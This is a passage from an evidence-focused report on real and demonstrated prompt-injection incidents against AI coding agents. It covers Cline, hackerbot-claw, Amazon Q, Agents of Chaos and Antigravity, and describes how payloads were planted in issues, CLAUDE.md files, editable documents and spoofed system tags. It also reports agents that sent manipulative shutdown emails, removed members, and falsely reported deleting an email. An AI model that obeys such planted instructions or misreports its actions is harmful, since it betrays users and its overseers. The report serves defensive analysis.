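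It is less certain that the same person published the bad version. Bargury attributes the theft and the release to glthub-actions with "HIGH confidence", but 20 days separate the issue from the release, and any GitHub user could have attacked the workflow until 9 February. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for Cline. Khan writes only that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw. Bargury also mistakenly describes the incident as an attack on Cline's extension for the VS Code editor, which Cline found to be unaffected, and writes that the attacker's deleted scripts could not be recovered but lists one as recovered.

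Cline also wrongly told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token. Its staff had deleted the wrong npm token, and the page they used to check showed no active tokens. They had not tried the old token to see whether it still worked. Rizwan writes that Cline now tests the credential itself.

The case also shows that a demonstration can look almost the same as an attack. Khan had tested his payloads in a public copy of Cline's repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker found them there. In late January, a search of GitHub could have found almost the same text in Khan's test issues and in the attack on Cline. Khan later had to clarify, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he had not tested on Cline's own repository.

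### Attempts that the model refused

The best public records of injection come from failed attacks. In late February and early March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the workflows of several open-source projects. Its page described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but outsiders can't confirm this from the page. Many of the workflows' logs were public, and in *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) collected public logs from seven targets for StepSecurity, which sells protection for such workflows.

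One target, ambient-code/platform, used Claude to review proposed changes. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads for a project. The new version contained instructions to alter the project's README, push the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The job's log shows that the workflow fetched the attacker's copy of the project and instructed the model to read CLAUDE.md.

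The log hid the model's output, but a job summary preserved its tool calls and written reasoning. The model identified the instructions as an injection, declined to follow them and posted a public warning. It responded the same way to a second pull request, which disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines. The evidence therefore documents placement, retrieval and ingestion, as well as the refusal. Nobody has published as complete a record of the attack on Cline, which succeeded.

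Sharma also credits the workflow's restrictions. They would have blocked file changes and pushes, and therefore two of the attacker's three requests, even if the model had tried to comply. But they allowed the model to comment on pull requests, so only its refusal prevented the third, a false approval comment.

On 27 February, hackerbot-claw also opened two issues in the main repository for Datadog's monitoring agent (ordinary software, not an AI agent). *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reproduces both payloads in full. One instructed Datadog's issue-sorting model to label every open issue. The other instructed it to add the attacker to the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The job's output contains the model's statement that it had recognised the manipulation and would carry on with its normal work.

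Hamsen and colleagues conclude that the workflow "was not vulnerable to prompt injection", but two refusals are not enough to show that. If payloads like these worked 10% of the time, two in a row would both fail 81% of the time. Their article cites Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6. They also found that a hijacked model could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository. That finding is more reassuring because it holds even if the model follows an attacker's instructions.

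The campaign's successful attacks got workflows to run the attacker's commands, without hijacking a model. In another Datadog repository, the attacker hid a shell command in a file's name, and a workflow ran it. In awesome-go, a popular list of software, a workflow ran the attacker's code, which contained a command to send out an access token. A headline about an AI bot breaking into well-known projects would be fair if the account's description of itself is accurate, but the AI would be the attacker. These break-ins are not evidence that agents obey planted text.

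Even the number of successes is uncertain. Sharma writes in his introduction that the attacker ran code in at least four of the seven targets, but in his summary he writes at least six. He had to infer some of these from timing, such as a pause of about two and a half minutes in one of Datadog's build logs. Datadog's audit logs are better evidence because they record the attacker pushing a branch and a harmless commit. Datadog's timeline puts this two minutes after the second command ran.

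After the attacker took over the repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the public evidence was unavailable for a while because the repository and its workflow history went offline. Sharma had only a cached search result and suggested that the attacker might have used the credentials of the project's own bot. He later identified a stolen personal access token, using the logs and a statement from Trivy's maker. Anyone quoting an early incident report should check for later updates.

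### A destructive prompt that didn't reach the agent

In July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant for VS Code, with an attacker's prompt in it. The attacker had used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add the prompt to the extension's code. The prompt told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider (2025), which credits 404 Media with the first report.

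AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) states that the code "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". According to the more precise CVE entry, reproduced in *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the added code did run when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling the command-line program that was supposed to receive the prompt. The prompt therefore reached users' computers but not a model.

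AWS has an interest in reporting that no customer suffered harm. But its claim is about code it released publicly, and the bulletin gives the hash of the faulty version, so anyone who kept a copy can look for the error. That makes the claim easier to verify than a company's statement that it searched its logs and found nothing.

The attacker changed the program around the agent, so this was also not indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, where the agent finds the text in a page or file while doing a task. If the call had worked, the agent's trace might well have shown the destructive prompt as a request from the user, and an investigator without the extension's code could have blamed the developer.

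### Two demonstrations

The closest match to the rogue endpoint claim comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a research project in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran on OpenClaw and had email, a shell and access to a chat server. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing text files, where the researcher could still edit it.

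The researcher then added "holidays", days on which agents had to behave in a certain way. On "Agents' Security Test Day", they were supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a table of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

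The text was certainly planted, because the people who planted it wrote the paper. They put the full chat logs online, which don't include all of the model's input, but the email matched the invented holiday closely enough that the model very likely ingested the planted text.

The evidence that the document caused the action is stronger for the email than for the removals. The question about the date didn't mention shutting anything down, so the instruction for the email almost certainly came from the document. For the removals, the researcher had also asked Ash directly to enforce the bans. In another of the paper's tests, agents did most of what strangers asked, so the request might have been enough without the table in the document. A control run with the same request but no table would have helped to separate the effects of the request and the table.

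The members were removed, but the paper describes the shutdowns only as attempts. The distinction matters because these agents' reports of what they did can be wrong. In a different test, Ash reported that it had deleted a secret email, but its owner then found the email still in the mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues write that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates" and that one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. They're right, but the case therefore can't show how often an agent would obey such a document. They also describe a test in which an agent rejected encoded instructions, instructions in an image and fake administrator tags, and they acknowledge that they did not record every failed attempt.

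The second demonstration is a researcher's November 2025 test of Google's Antigravity, separate from the test that used one-pixel type. AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reproduces the researcher's blog post. Antigravity's system prompt described a special tag for messages from the application and instructed the model to follow those messages strictly without mentioning them. The software did not remove this tag from fetched web pages, so an attacker could write it into a page.

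The researcher's page used the tag to point the model to a second passage, with instructions to save a short text in a new file. When the researcher asked Antigravity to review the page, the model called its file-writing tool. The user still had to accept the change in this example, though Antigravity has a setting that skips the review.

The researcher reports that the attack "succeeded every time" with the tag and less often without it, but gives no number of runs. The comparison suggests that the tag made the payload more effective, though the evidence would be stronger with the counts.

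Google replied that this was "Intended Behavior" and pointed to a known issue. Under CISA's rules the test is a proof of concept, although readers who find it in an incident database could easily mistake it for a real attack. Such flaws can stay out of official catalogues because a vendor that considers a behaviour intended has little reason to request a CVE number for it. Without that number CISA can't list the flaw, even if somebody later uses it against a real victim.

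### The evidence for each link

In the table, "documented" means someone has published a record or object that others can examine, and "reported" means the evidence is mainly a participant's account.

| Case and who published the evidence | Placement | Retrieval | Ingestion | Causation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline: attack (the vendor and two outside researchers) | Documented in GH Archive | Inferred from the workflow's settings | Inferred from the workflow's settings | Inferred, with a replication on a copy | Bad release documented; token theft through the injection inferred |
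| hackerbot-claw against ambient-code: attempt (a security company, from public logs) | Documented | Documented | Documented | None: the model refused | None |
| hackerbot-claw against Datadog's issues: attempt (the target) | Documented | Documented | Documented in the model's replies | None: the model refused | None |
| Amazon Q: attempt (the vendor) | Documented in version 1.84.0 | Documented: users had installed it | None: the call failed | None | None |
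| *Agents of Chaos*: demonstration (the researchers) | Documented | Reported | Very likely from the matching email | Strong for the email, unclear for the removals | Removals reported; shutdowns only attempted |
| Antigravity: demonstration (the researcher) | Documented | Reported | Reported | Reported, without counts | Proposed file change reported |

An ideal public case would be a successful injection by a real attacker, with a published trace, victim telemetry and a replication. None of these cases, nor any other 2026 incident discussed so far, has all three. The Cline case lacks a published trace. The hackerbot-claw injections have something close to a trace, but it shows only refusals. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't qualify because no outsider planted the instructions. A complete case may exist but have attracted little attention.

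### How reports overstate these cases

Calling a demonstration an attack is the easiest error to make, because researchers themselves talk about attacking a system. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) accurately describes four pieces of research published in July 2026, but its title for search engines is "four July attacks, one shared flaw", and many people will see only that title. The roles can also be hard to tell apart within a single case, as they were in Levine and colleagues' account of the Clawsights skill.

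A report can overstate an attack's success by counting downloads as compromised machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a company blog, which gives about 4,000 as the number of downloads. The two numbers can differ because the same computer can download a package several times, automated build systems download packages too, and a user can turn off the installation scripts that this attack relied on. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* similarly says that the malicious version put OpenClaw on "roughly 4,000 developer systems". Microsoft's "small but noticeable uptick" confirms that there were installations, but not how many.

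Both articles also present the likely cause as established. LWN's excerpt says a bot read the issue title, interpreted it as an instruction and executed it. The Next Web says a prompt-injected title let attackers steal the token, contrasts this with the refusals in the hackerbot-claw campaign, and concludes that the model's defences are inconsistent. That conclusion is probably right, since controlled tests have found the same payload working in some runs and failing in others. But these two cases are poor evidence for it, because they involved different models and payloads, and nobody has published a record of the successful run.

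The security company Socket handled the same uncertainty better by calling the incident a "suspected" cache poisoning attack in its headline. The web shop's colleague could similarly mark each causal link in her own report as recorded or inferred, and name the record where there is one. If she cited Cline as a precedent, she could fairly write that an injection probably led to the theft of a publishing token.

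### Why confirmed cases are rare

The table also doesn't show that successful injections are rare, because failed attempts are much easier to notice. When the model refused hackerbot-claw's instructions, it posted a warning on a public page. Lan and colleagues found that an agent that obeys may give no sign of it in its final answer.

A count of confirmed cases can't serve as an estimate of how common the attacks are, because nobody knows how many attempts succeed or what share of successes and refusals becomes public. As an invented example, suppose that attackers make 100 attempts, of which 10 succeed and 90 are refused. If half of the refusals become public but only one success in 20 does, the public record will contain about 45 refusals and, on average, half a success. The true ratio of refusals to successes is 9 to 1, but the published ratio is 90 to 1.

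Victims may also be unable to confirm what happened. Most don't keep full traces, and a company that suspects an injection may not want to publish its logs. Attackers also remove evidence. The person who attacked Cline renamed and closed the issue within minutes, and the issue, the scripts and the account have since disappeared. Bargury could recover the title only because an independent archive had copied it. An instruction on an ordinary web page or in a private email would have left no such copy.

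Cline's users learned of the stolen token because somebody used it to publish a package that visibly installed another program. If the thief had not used the token, the public evidence would have been a deleted issue, some odd failures in the nightly builds and an anonymous email, and Cline would have gone on believing it had revoked the token.
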